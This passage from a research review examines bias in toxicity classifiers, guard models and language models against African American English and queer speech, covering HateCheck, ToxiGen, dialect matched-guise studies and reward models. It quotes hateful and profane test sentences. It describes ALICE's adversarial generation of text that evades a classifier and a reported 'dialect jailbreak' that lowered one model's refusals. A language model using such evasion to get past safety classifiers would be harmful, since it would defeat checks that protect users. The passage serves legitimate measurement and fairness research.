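- **Auxiliary verbs**, such as "we was" and "finna" (about to), in 4,169 tweets.
- **Aspectual markers**, which show how an action extends over time, such as habitual "be" in "he be", in 1,211 tweets.
- **Preverbal markers**, such as "ain't" and "she done", in 1,893 tweets.
- **Syntactic properties**, mainly multiple negation such as "don't never", in 138 tweets.

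None of the four feature categories made much difference to how often the classifiers flagged tweets. The Davidson classifier labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each category as offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the AAE tweets. The Founta classifier labelled 20.3% to 21.7% as abusive, compared with 19.9% overall. Results for tweets with these features were also similar to those for other tweets, both before and after swear words were removed, except in the syntactic category, which had only 33 tweets in that comparison.

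Every tweet in this comparison had a high AAE probability, so the result shows only that AAE tweets with a listed phrase are flagged about as often as other AAE tweets. Grammar may still matter, because the comparison didn't test the same tweets in Standard American English. The comparison group also contains AAE grammar that the lists miss, such as omitted verbs, which a list of phrases can't detect. The lists also capture more than AAE grammar. They include "gonna" and "wanna", which many Americans use, and phrases such as "bitches be", in which the profanity could raise the flag rate by itself. Harris and colleagues call for a direct comparison with equivalent standard sentences.

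### Six tools, from tweets to interviews

These audits used classifiers that researchers had built for the purpose. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, instead tested six existing tools. Perspective and two open-source models, Detoxify and Detoxify Unbiased, score toxicity. Flair, Vader and TextBlob score sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Flair learns from labelled examples, while Vader and TextBlob use word lists and hand-written rules.

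Resende and colleagues ran the tools on four collections of text:

- 500 tweets, half of them classed as AAE.
- Automatic captions from 634 YouTube reviews of acclaimed films, each with a single speaker.
- 142 interviews from CORAAL, a collection of recorded speech by African Americans.
- 39 interviews from the Buckeye corpus, with white speakers from central Ohio.

The film reviews vary little in topic, and the interviews come from speakers whose race is known. Resende and colleagues counted the expressions in each utterance that appear in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with more than 1,800 entries.

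The difference was largest on Twitter, where the top fifth of Perspective scores started at 0.25 for tweets without a listed expression and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one. To see whether other properties of the tweets explained this, Resende and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimated the link between AAE expressions and the score while holding fixed parts of speech and word categories, including swearing, sexual words and informal language. The table gives the weight of the AAE expressions where it was statistically significant, and a dash where it wasn't.

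| Tool | Twitter | YouTube | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Detoxify | 0.18 | – | 0.18 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | – | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Flair | – | – | −0.94 |
| Vader | 0.09 | 0.06 | – |
| TextBlob | – | – | – |

(Flair's minus sign means a more negative sentiment. For the others, a positive number means a more toxic or more negative score.)

Only Perspective showed the effect in all three settings. TextBlob showed it in none, and Vader's weights were small. Resende and colleagues suggest that these two rule-based tools do better because their rules don't take AAE into account. For the toxicity tools on Twitter, swear words had much larger weights (0.86 to 1.28) than AAE expressions. But swearing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the overall results didn't change significantly when Resende and colleagues left out all utterances with any of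 363 swear words.

To control for meaning, they looked for pairs of sentences with similar content but scores at opposite extremes. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. The split was much closer for YouTube, where the sentence with the worse score had more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. The control is loose, because the similarity threshold admits sentences that only share a topic, and the pairs combine results for toxicity and sentiment.

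A bigger problem is that the dictionary count may not measure dialect. The white interviewees used about 0.97 listed expressions per sentence and the African American interviewees 0.96. In the film reviews, both groups averaged 1.03. Many entries are presumably ordinary English words with an additional meaning in AAE, and a simple count includes them whichever meaning is intended. The weights in the table therefore show that the tools' scores depend on certain words and phrases, whoever uses them.

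The regression also included a variable for group. On Twitter, where this meant AAE or mainstream tweets, the AAE tweets still scored somewhat higher on all three toxicity tools. In the interviews, the only setting where the speakers were known, it meant African American or white speakers and made no significant difference to scores from any of the six tools. This could be because interviewees speak more formally than people tweet, or because transcripts can lose dialect features that spelling makes visible in a tweet. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24, while Detoxify's score rose from 0.03 to 0.76.

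### Drag queens and non-binary users

In some communities, people publicly identify themselves as members, so researchers don't have to guess membership from language. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used Perspective to score tweets by drag queens. They were interested in mock impoliteness, insults exchanged without hostility, which linguists have described as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility from others.

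Dias Oliva and colleagues also scored white nationalists' accounts, and Perspective rated a considerable number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'. The comparison clearly shows toxicity scores failing to measure harm, but it is weaker evidence of how Perspective ranks individual tweets. An account's average includes everything its owner posts, and a white nationalist may post plenty of bland announcements. Some of the drag queens' tweets may also be rude enough to meet Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, even when nobody takes offence.

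USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a later audit by USC researcher Dorn, which found that tweets from less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. The researchers think algorithms probably mistake language common in queer communities for harm. That would explain the pattern, but the scores alone can't rule out differences in topic. People who often face hostility may quote it or argue against it, which would put hostile words in their posts for reasons unrelated to how their community talks.

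### Few audits of current systems

Few audits from 2025 and 2026 test current moderation services or guard models, which are language models trained to screen the prompts and answers of other models, on posts by AAE speakers. The results above come from word-weight classifiers of 2019, BERT models of 2022 and tools available by early 2024, and newer systems may do better or worse.

One obstacle to these audits is a shortage of suitable data. Harris and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the field lacked a collection of posts by Black speakers of AAE with reliable labels for hate speech. Such a collection would let researchers compare false positive rates directly, without inferring dialect from words or guessing how much of each group's speech is hostile. Another obstacle is that platforms don't disclose exactly how they identify hate speech. Perspective, the most widely audited tool, is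 due to close at the end of 2026, so researchers have less than three months left to score such a collection with it.

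## Word-level tests: profanity, slurs and identity terms

Audits of real posts rarely show which flags are errors or which words triggered the flags. Researchers who write their own test sentences know in advance whether each one is harmful, and they can change a single word to see how the score changes. These sentences are simpler than real posts, so the tests show what a classifier reacts to, but not how often it makes mistakes on a real platform.

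### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Early toxicity classifiers from Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, which were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They listed 51 identity terms and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments.

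| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set. It is approximate because the published figures are rounded. By this estimate, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

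To test for the effect, Dixon and colleagues inserted the identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" (non-toxic) and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" (toxic). This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they calculated a false positive rate, FPR_t, and added up how far these rates lay from the overall one:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

A sum of zero means the choice of term makes no difference. A second sum, calculated the same way, covers false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier missed.

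These sums depend on the score at which a classifier starts to flag texts. The AUC, a common measure that doesn't depend on this threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. But if a classifier scores every sentence with "gay" too high by the same amount, the toxic ones among them still rank above the non-toxic ones, and the AUC for "gay" doesn't show the error. Dixon and colleagues therefore mixed the sentences for each term with an equal number from the whole set, so that inflated scores would change the ranking.

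They then tried to correct the imbalance. For the most affected terms, they added a total of 4,620 sentences from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic, until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole dataset. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random sentences from Wikipedia articles added instead. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original | With random sentences | With neutral mentions |
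|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false positive rate, summed | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rate, summed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

A sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 in one run, so the totals presumably cover all ten. In that case, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points in the original model and about 10 after the correction. Random sentences did not help, so the uneven mentions must have caused part of the bias, though perhaps not all of it. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments (0.01%) than overall (0.03%), yet its false positive rate seems to be among the highest in the chart, next to that of "queer". The network had few examples of the word and may have treated it like related words.

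The toxic templates shown in the paper all contain openly hostile words such as "hate" or "gross". The test therefore measures how much identity terms shift a score, but provides little evidence of whether a classifier recognizes harm. The shift also appears in real comments. Reichert and colleagues trained several classifiers on Civil Comments and found false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mention a social group as for other comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) provides a large test set of real comments with annotated identity references for this kind of measurement.

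### Crossing profanity with hatefulness

Swearing and hate often occur together, so a test for swear words has to separate them. The usual design uses four kinds of sentence, which contain both swearing and hate, only swearing, only hate, or neither.

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **With profanity** | "What is it with you fucking women?" | "That's a great fucking idea." |
| **Without profanity** | "Muslims belong in a zoo." | "I live with two Muslims." |

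A program that flags every text with a swear word and no others would classify the top left and bottom right sentences correctly, just as a perfect detector of hate would, but it would get the other two wrong. If 90% of a test set consists of profane hate and harmless text without profanity, this program scores 90%, and the score doesn't show that it detects only swear words. A test can distinguish it from a perfect detector only by including harmless profanity or hate without profanity.

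Results for one of these cells alone can mislead as well, because a program that never flags anything classifies all harmless profanity correctly. A simple combined score is the share of profanity-free hate that a system flags minus the share of harmless profanity that it flags. This score is 100 points for a perfect detector, −100 for the swear-word program, and 0 for a program that flags everything or nothing.

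A program that flags every mention of a social group would also score 100 on the sentences above, since the hateful one mentions Muslims and the harmless one with swearing mentions no group. To rule this out, a test also needs harmless sentences that mention groups.

### HateCheck: slurs, swear words and mentions of groups

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of test sentences that covers all of these cases. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier work, interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, and settled on 29 tests. Eighteen contain different expressions of hate, and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them. Most sentences come from templates that name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with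 the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

HateCheck tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson data and one on the Founta data, and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged as hateful.

| Test | Should it be flagged? | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
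|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | Yes | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmless profanity | No | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate with a slur | Yes | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | No | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Implicit derogation ("belong in a zoo") | Yes | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | No | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
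| Positive mention of a group | No | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | No | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | No | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |

The first two rows seem encouraging, since three of the systems flagged most profane attacks and almost no harmless swearing. SiftNinja also did well on harmless swearing because it flagged very little except slurs.

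All four systems flagged reclaimed uses of slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two tests contain different mixes of slurs, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that any system distinguished reclaimed from hateful uses. Accuracy varied by word; for example, the Davidson model was right about 89.5% of sentences with the reclaimed n-word ending in "-a", while the other three were wrong about all of them. But the Davidson model was wrong about every reclaimed use of "queer", whereas the Founta model was right about 73.3%. Davidson's coders had probably labeled most tweets with the n-word "offensive" rather than "hate speech", so the model could learn a label for each word without learning to recognize reclaimed uses.

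The Davidson model flagged 71.4% of implicitly derogatory sentences such as "Muslims belong in a zoo", but it also flagged 79.4% of neutral ones such as "I live with two Muslims". A reaction to identity terms alone would explain both figures. Perspective separated these two kinds of sentence much better (85.0% against 15.9%), so it must have used more than the name of the group. It still flagged almost half of the positive statements, such as "I love immigrants".

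Two choices by Röttger and colleagues help explain the low rates for harmless profanity. They merged every label except hateful in the Davidson and Founta data, including offensive and abusive, into a single non-hateful label, so the BERT models trained on thousands of tweets full of swearing that counted as non-hateful. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score rather than the toxicity score. Swearing alone therefore rarely set off these hate speech detectors, but toxicity scores may still respond to it, and by Jigsaw's definition they should.

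Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result on one test shows only that a system lacks one specific weakness. Published examples of harmless profanity, such as "Shit, I forgot my keys", mention no social group. So a system that flags swearing only when it appears beside an identity term would pass both profanity tests but still flag a profane compliment to Black people.

General-purpose language models have a similar problem with slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck error rates for models given a definition of hate speech but not trained for the task. On average across several definitions, Llama 3 misclassified 5.7% of harmless profanity and 70.7% of reclaimed slurs. The older Flan-T5 misclassified 26.2% and 48.3%, respectively. Llama 3 also flagged 93.8% of sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

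### ToxiGen: hostility without slurs or swearing

HateCheck has only 140 sentences of implicit derogation. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic. By the paper's word-list check, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slur, compared with 30.2% of the Davidson data and 26.1% of the Founta data. One of the paper's examples of implicit toxicity is that a group was "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else".

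The dataset by Hartvigsen and colleagues has about equally many toxic and benign statements about each group, so neither swear words nor group names predict the label. To get this balance, they collected 20 to 50 benign sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and a second set of implicitly toxic sentences from hate forums and Reddit. They then prompted GPT-3 with a few sentences from one set, and it generated similar ones.

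For about 14,000 statements they added a method called ALICE, which makes the text harder for a toxicity classifier. When GPT-3 chooses the next word, ALICE adds the classifier's judgment to the language model's own preference:

score = 0.5 · log p(word, given the text so far) + 0.5 · log p(chosen class, given the text with the word)

When the examples are toxic, the chosen class is "benign", so the method favours hostile text that the classifier misses. When the examples are benign, the chosen class is "toxic", so the method favours harmless text that the classifier flags.

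Two existing classifiers, HateBERT (a version of BERT adapted to abusive language) and a RoBERTa model from Zhou and colleagues, did little better than guessing on the human-checked test set, each with an AUC of 0.57. Some of the statements were deliberately difficult because ALICE had tuned them against HateBERT. But almost 95% of the full collection comes from ordinary prompting, and RoBERTa, which was not the target, did just as badly. These classifiers have few cues to use when the obvious words are absent and the groups are balanced.

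Further training on ToxiGen raised the AUC to 0.96 for HateBERT and 0.93 for RoBERTa. But ToxiGen's toxic statements imitate hate forums and its benign ones imitate news and blogs, so a classifier can learn to separate them by style or topic as well as by harm. On three datasets of mostly human-written text, HateBERT improved to between 0.66 and 0.71 and RoBERTa to between 0.54 and 0.70. The gains suggest that some of what the classifiers learned was general, but much of it was specific to ToxiGen.

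The labels are also noisy, because they record whether the examples given to GPT-3 were toxic, not whether its output was. In a check of 250 statements, human raters judged 95.2% of the ordinary statements labeled benign to be non-toxic, but only 67.7% of the ordinary statements labeled toxic to be toxic. For ALICE's toxic-labeled statements, the figure was 40.3%. A classifier or probe trained on these labels therefore learns from many "toxic" examples that demean nobody.

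### Masking and inserting profanity

HateCheck compares different sentences, so the profane and plain ones may differ in more than profanity. *Profanity as a cue*, a March 2026 conference paper by Ye, Song and colleagues that was not peer reviewed, changes the profanity within a sentence. It covers Perspective, Llama Guard 3 (a model trained for moderation), and four open language models given a plain request to classify a text: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (8 and 14 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion).

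Ye and colleagues made three changes to sentences from HateCheck:

- **Masking** replaces the profane word with a blank.
- **Tagging** replaces it with the label "profanity", so the model still learns that the writer swore.
- **Inserting** adds a swear word to the end of a sentence that had none, as in "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. Fuck."

Masking made all the systems worse at detecting profane hate, Perspective most of all. But it made them much better at classifying harmless swearing as harmless, often with near-perfect accuracy. Tagging reduced the detection of hate far less than masking did, so the models seem to use the presence of swearing and not just particular words. Inserting a swear word hardly changed how the language models classified hateful sentences, but it made them flag many more harmless ones.

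The results for masked hate are hard to interpret. About half of the profane hateful sentences appear to be HateCheck's sentences with slurs. In "You are just a [slur] to me", the slur is the whole insult. Once it is masked, readers can't tell whether the sentence is hostile, so a system that stops flagging it has not made a mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change whether a sentence comes across as hateful.

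It is also unclear which sentences went into each group. The table of selection rules assigns HateCheck's harmless profanity to "hateful, profane" and its profane hate to "harmless, not profane". The rows are probably in the wrong order, because the results would make no sense otherwise, but readers have to guess the correct order.

Adding a swear word can also change a sentence's meaning. "I live with two Muslims" is neutral, but "I live with two Muslims. Fuck." sounds like a complaint about them. So some of the new flags on harmless sentences may be reasonable.

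Ye and colleagues draw conclusions about three kinds of model:

- **Larger models** reacted more strongly to inserted profanity in harmless sentences. "Larger" means 12 or 14 billion parameters as opposed to 8 billion, and only Qwen 3 appears in two sizes, so differences between model families could account for much of this.
- **Models that reasoned step by step** made fewer such errors if they were large and more if they were small. The prompt for this condition told them to check for profanity first and then decide about hate, so the instruction itself may have drawn attention to the swearing.
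- **Llama Guard 3** was the most robust, which they attribute to its training for moderation. It did best on unaltered harmless swearing. But their charts order ten systems by how much each change affected them, and Llama Guard is in the middle both for masking profane hate and for inserting profanity into harmless sentences.

The appendix gives results for a second dataset, REACT, which has separate labels for hatefulness and profanity. Its texts are about groups such as LGBTQ people and Russian speakers, in languages that include Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The table shows the average share of texts that each system flagged as hateful when the prompt contained no examples. The last column is the share of hateful texts without profanity that were flagged, minus the share of harmless texts with profanity that were flagged.

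| System | Hate, no profanity | Hate, profanity | Harmless, profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13% | 60% | 5% | 0% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 8% | 2% | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 23% | 3% | 35 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 80% | 12% | 2% | 52 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 90% | 23% | 3% | 51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 17% | 3% | 60 |

Every system flags texts more often when they contain profanity, whether or not they are hateful. But hateful content affects the language models' verdicts more than swearing does. They all flagged hate without swearing several times as often as swearing without hate, or at least two and a half times as often for Llama Guard. A swear-word detector would have a difference of −100, and none of the language models comes close to that.

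The claim about Llama Guard does not hold for these texts, where the system flagged 23% of the harmless profanity, as much as any other system. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference for three of the four general models, including both larger ones, and raised it slightly for Llama 3.1. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped most models find hate without profanity, but made some of them flag more harmless profanity. With the examples, Qwen 3 8B found 85% of the hate without profanity, up from 64%, and flagged 28% of the harmless profanity, up from 12%.

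Some of the errors on harmless texts with profanity may reflect disagreement about the label. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of those texts, compared with 96% of harmless texts without profanity.

### Why the results on harmless profanity conflict

Röttger and colleagues found that systems flagged at most 2% of harmless swearing. Ye and colleagues used sentences from the same test set and concluded that profanity alone frequently triggers false alarms. Both findings can be right because the systems were doing different tasks.

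Perspective's result probably reflects which score was used. Ye and colleagues describe Perspective as a toxicity classifier and don't mention its identity attack score. If they used the toxicity score, it measured rudeness, and counting its results as errors about hate judges it on a task it wasn't built for. Perspective flagged only 5% of REACT's harmless profanity, which doesn't fit this explanation well, but it flagged little in that dataset overall, perhaps because of the languages.

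The BERT models had learned from labels that put ordinary swearing in the non-hateful class. The language models in *Profanity as a cue* had no such training, and their prompt included no definition of hate speech and no note that swearing can be harmless. It did assign them the role of a content-safety moderator, which may encourage caution. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, where prompts included a definition, the error rate was 5.7% for Llama 3 and 26.2% for Flan-T5, which suggests that both the wording of the task and the choice of model matter.

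The sentences may also differ, given the confusion over the selection rules. In REACT, harmless profanity can appear next to the name of a group, as in a remark that Black Namibians are "some of the best fucking people out there". This is a harder case than swearing about lost keys, and probably closer to the cases that moderation gets wrong.

### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues carried out the broadest recent comparison. They combined HateCheck with *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which has similar tests in ten other languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. They compared implicit derogation with harmless sentences that look like hate: mentions of groups, hate quoted to condemn it, negated hate and harmless profanity. For English, they also included reclaimed slurs and harmless words that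 resemble slurs.

The hateful sentences contain no offensive words and many of the harmless ones do, so a system that relies on such words should rank the harmless sentences as more hateful. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). As a standard for comparison, they used the individual native speakers who had labelled the sentences when the test sets were made.

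| System | English: harmless flagged | English: implicit hate missed | English: AUC | AUC in all eleven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.54–0.87 |
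| Native speakers | – | – | 0.99 | 0.70–0.99 |

(The word list and the native speakers give only yes or no answers. Their figures are the average of the share of hateful sentences they flagged and the share of harmless sentences they left alone, which is comparable to an AUC.)

The word list flagged harmless English sentences more often than hateful ones. Most of the implicit hate it caught contained identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. Although the toxicity classifier was trained on examples, it was barely better than chance in English.

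Systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where the systems had a low standard to meet because annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The standard is highest in English, partly because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge a message largely by its form, not by what it does. This is convincing for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but it goes too far for the larger guard models in English. Doing worse than people doesn't show what a system relies on. These models ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one in 84% to 87% of pairs on a test where judging by offensive words would favor the wrong answer, so they could hardly have relied on those words alone.

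In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard model to 0.81 for the large one. This is a better test of scale than the one by Ye and colleagues, because the two models differ more in size and come from the same family. However, AUC measures how well a model separates hate from harmless text overall, and a larger model can do this better while still reacting strongly to a swear word. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, all three guard models stayed close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.59.

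The Hindi results show why tests need to measure both false positives and false negatives. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, so it would look perfectly fair in a study that measured only false positives. But it also missed all of the hateful sentences, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test sentences.

Sabadin and Harding are founders of Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston, the third researcher, advises it. The company stands to gain if readers conclude that existing moderation relies on words. The researchers disclose this, tested no Tuteliq product, and released the tested systems' answers to every sentence so others can check the figures.

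The test also disadvantages the guard models, because their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Such a policy may well treat a sentence that repeats hateful language as unsafe even when the sentence condemns the hate. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, and if its sentences were in the models' training data, the models would do worse on new ones.

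## Dialect tests that hold the meaning constant

A dialect test compares the same message in two varieties of English, such as "She is a teacher" and "She a teacher". The tests in HateCheck instead change a word within the same dialect.

### The matched-guise method

These tests are based on the matched-guise experiment from sociolinguistics, which Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. In the strictest version, one person makes both recordings, so only the language or dialect differs, and researchers attribute any difference in the ratings to listeners' attitudes towards it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a version outside the laboratory, in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, landlords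 offered far fewer appointments when the caller used AAE or Chicano English than when he used SAE.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They placed a tweet in an unfinished sentence, such as one beginning "A person who says" and ending "tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. They did this for 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations. For one pair of texts, the association of an adjective with AAE can be written as

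log p(adjective | AAE text) − log p(adjective | SAE text)

If a model gives "rude" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the SAE text, the log probabilities differ by log 2, or about 0.69. A value of zero means dialect has no effect. The measure shows how dialect shifts a judgement, but it doesn't test whether the model would express that judgement in conversation.

### Harsher judgements of dialect than of race

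The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe racial groups. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test with the tweet replaced by a description of the person as Black. The table lists the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with AAE and with Black people.

| Model | AAE speakers | People described as Black |
|---|---|---|
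| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic |
| T5 | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
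| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

Every model except GPT-2 associated AAE speakers with less favourable words than people chose for African Americans in 1933, and Black people with more favourable words than in any of the human studies. Training with human feedback may have widened the gap between the two. GPT-3, which had no such training, associated Black people with mildly negative words (an average of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2), while GPT-3.5 associated them with positive ones (1.05). The words for AAE speakers stayed about equally negative, at −1.15 and −1.03.

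In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, dialect also affected hypothetical decisions when the tweets had matched meanings. When one tweet was the only evidence about a defendant, the models chose conviction in 67.6% of cases for AAE and 59.1% for SAE. For a murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.3% of cases for AAE and 24.3% for SAE. However, when results for matched and unmatched tweets were combined, the smaller version of RoBERTa and one version of T5 chose death significantly less often for AAE.

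Hofmann and colleagues changed the grammar of short sentences while keeping their main words, which neither the rating studies nor the audits of real tweets did. They gave GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", and measured how strongly each AAE feature shifted the models towards the stereotypes of 1933. All eight features they tested had a significant effect. The average shift was 0.111 for habitual "be", 0.058 for a missing "is" or "are", and 0.013 for a missing third-person "-s". Both sentences in a pair have the same verb, so profanity cannot explain the result.

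### Stated identity in newer models

Later studies also find that models judge AAE more negatively, but their results differ when a prompt names the group. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method and found unfavourable associations with African Americans in every model, even when the prompt stated their race.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. AAE tweets got worse ratings than their SAE versions. The gap grew when the model rated both versions together, and grew again when the prompt included each tweet's dialect label.

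Kondapally and colleagues present the effect of naming the dialect as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweet with a description of a Black person, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the AAE tweet and labeled its dialect, which draws attention to nonstandard language as well as to race. Rating two versions of one message side by side also encourages models to give different scores, and they have little besides dialect to base the difference on. The result still matters for systems that rank posts or job applicants against each other.

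*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026) compares dialect with stated identity more directly. Haq and Saldías had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as one of a Black male sales executive. Others had no biography and gave the instruction in AAE style, Singaporean English or plain SAE.

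Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user was described as Black than when he was described as white. With the AAE instruction, refusals nearly disappeared, an effect Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that any biography seems to have confused the model, though the Black one did so most. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. With about 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma was evasive 630 times after the Black biography, 116 times after the AAE instruction and 95 times after the plain SAE instruction. The AAE instruction therefore did no better than the plain SAE one, and the drop in refusals came from leaving out the biography. The white and Singaporean biographies together account for another 848 evasions.

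Completions presented people slightly more negatively after the AAE instruction than after plain SAE, by 0.006 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. This study measures how a model serves a user, while the matched-guise studies measure how it describes a speaker, so it could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In these studies, the evidence that models penalize AAE is much stronger than the evidence that they treat people described as Black more favourably. The more favourable treatment depends on the model and on how the prompt mentions race. The later studies mainly tested open-weight models, several of them small, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems of 2026.

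### Reward models

A chatbot can also pick up preferences about dialect from the reward model used to train it. A reward model takes a prompt and a possible reply and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the reply. It learns from pairs of replies in which somebody has marked the better one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that get high scores. If the reward model gives AAE low scores, the chatbot learns to avoid AAE.

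Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 such models. Twelve were separate scoring models. The other five were chatbots that had learned directly from preferences, and for these the score is

log [ π(reply | prompt) / π_ref(reply | prompt) ]

where π is the probability that the trained chatbot gives to the reply, and π_ref is the probability from the same chatbot before this training. A positive score means that training made the reply more likely.

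They used two collections of paired texts:

- **Machine-translated.** 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse reply. Ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules turned the prompts and replies into AAE.
- **Human-written.** 2,365 AAE texts with SAE equivalents written by people, including the 2,019 tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. These have no prompts and no better or worse replies.

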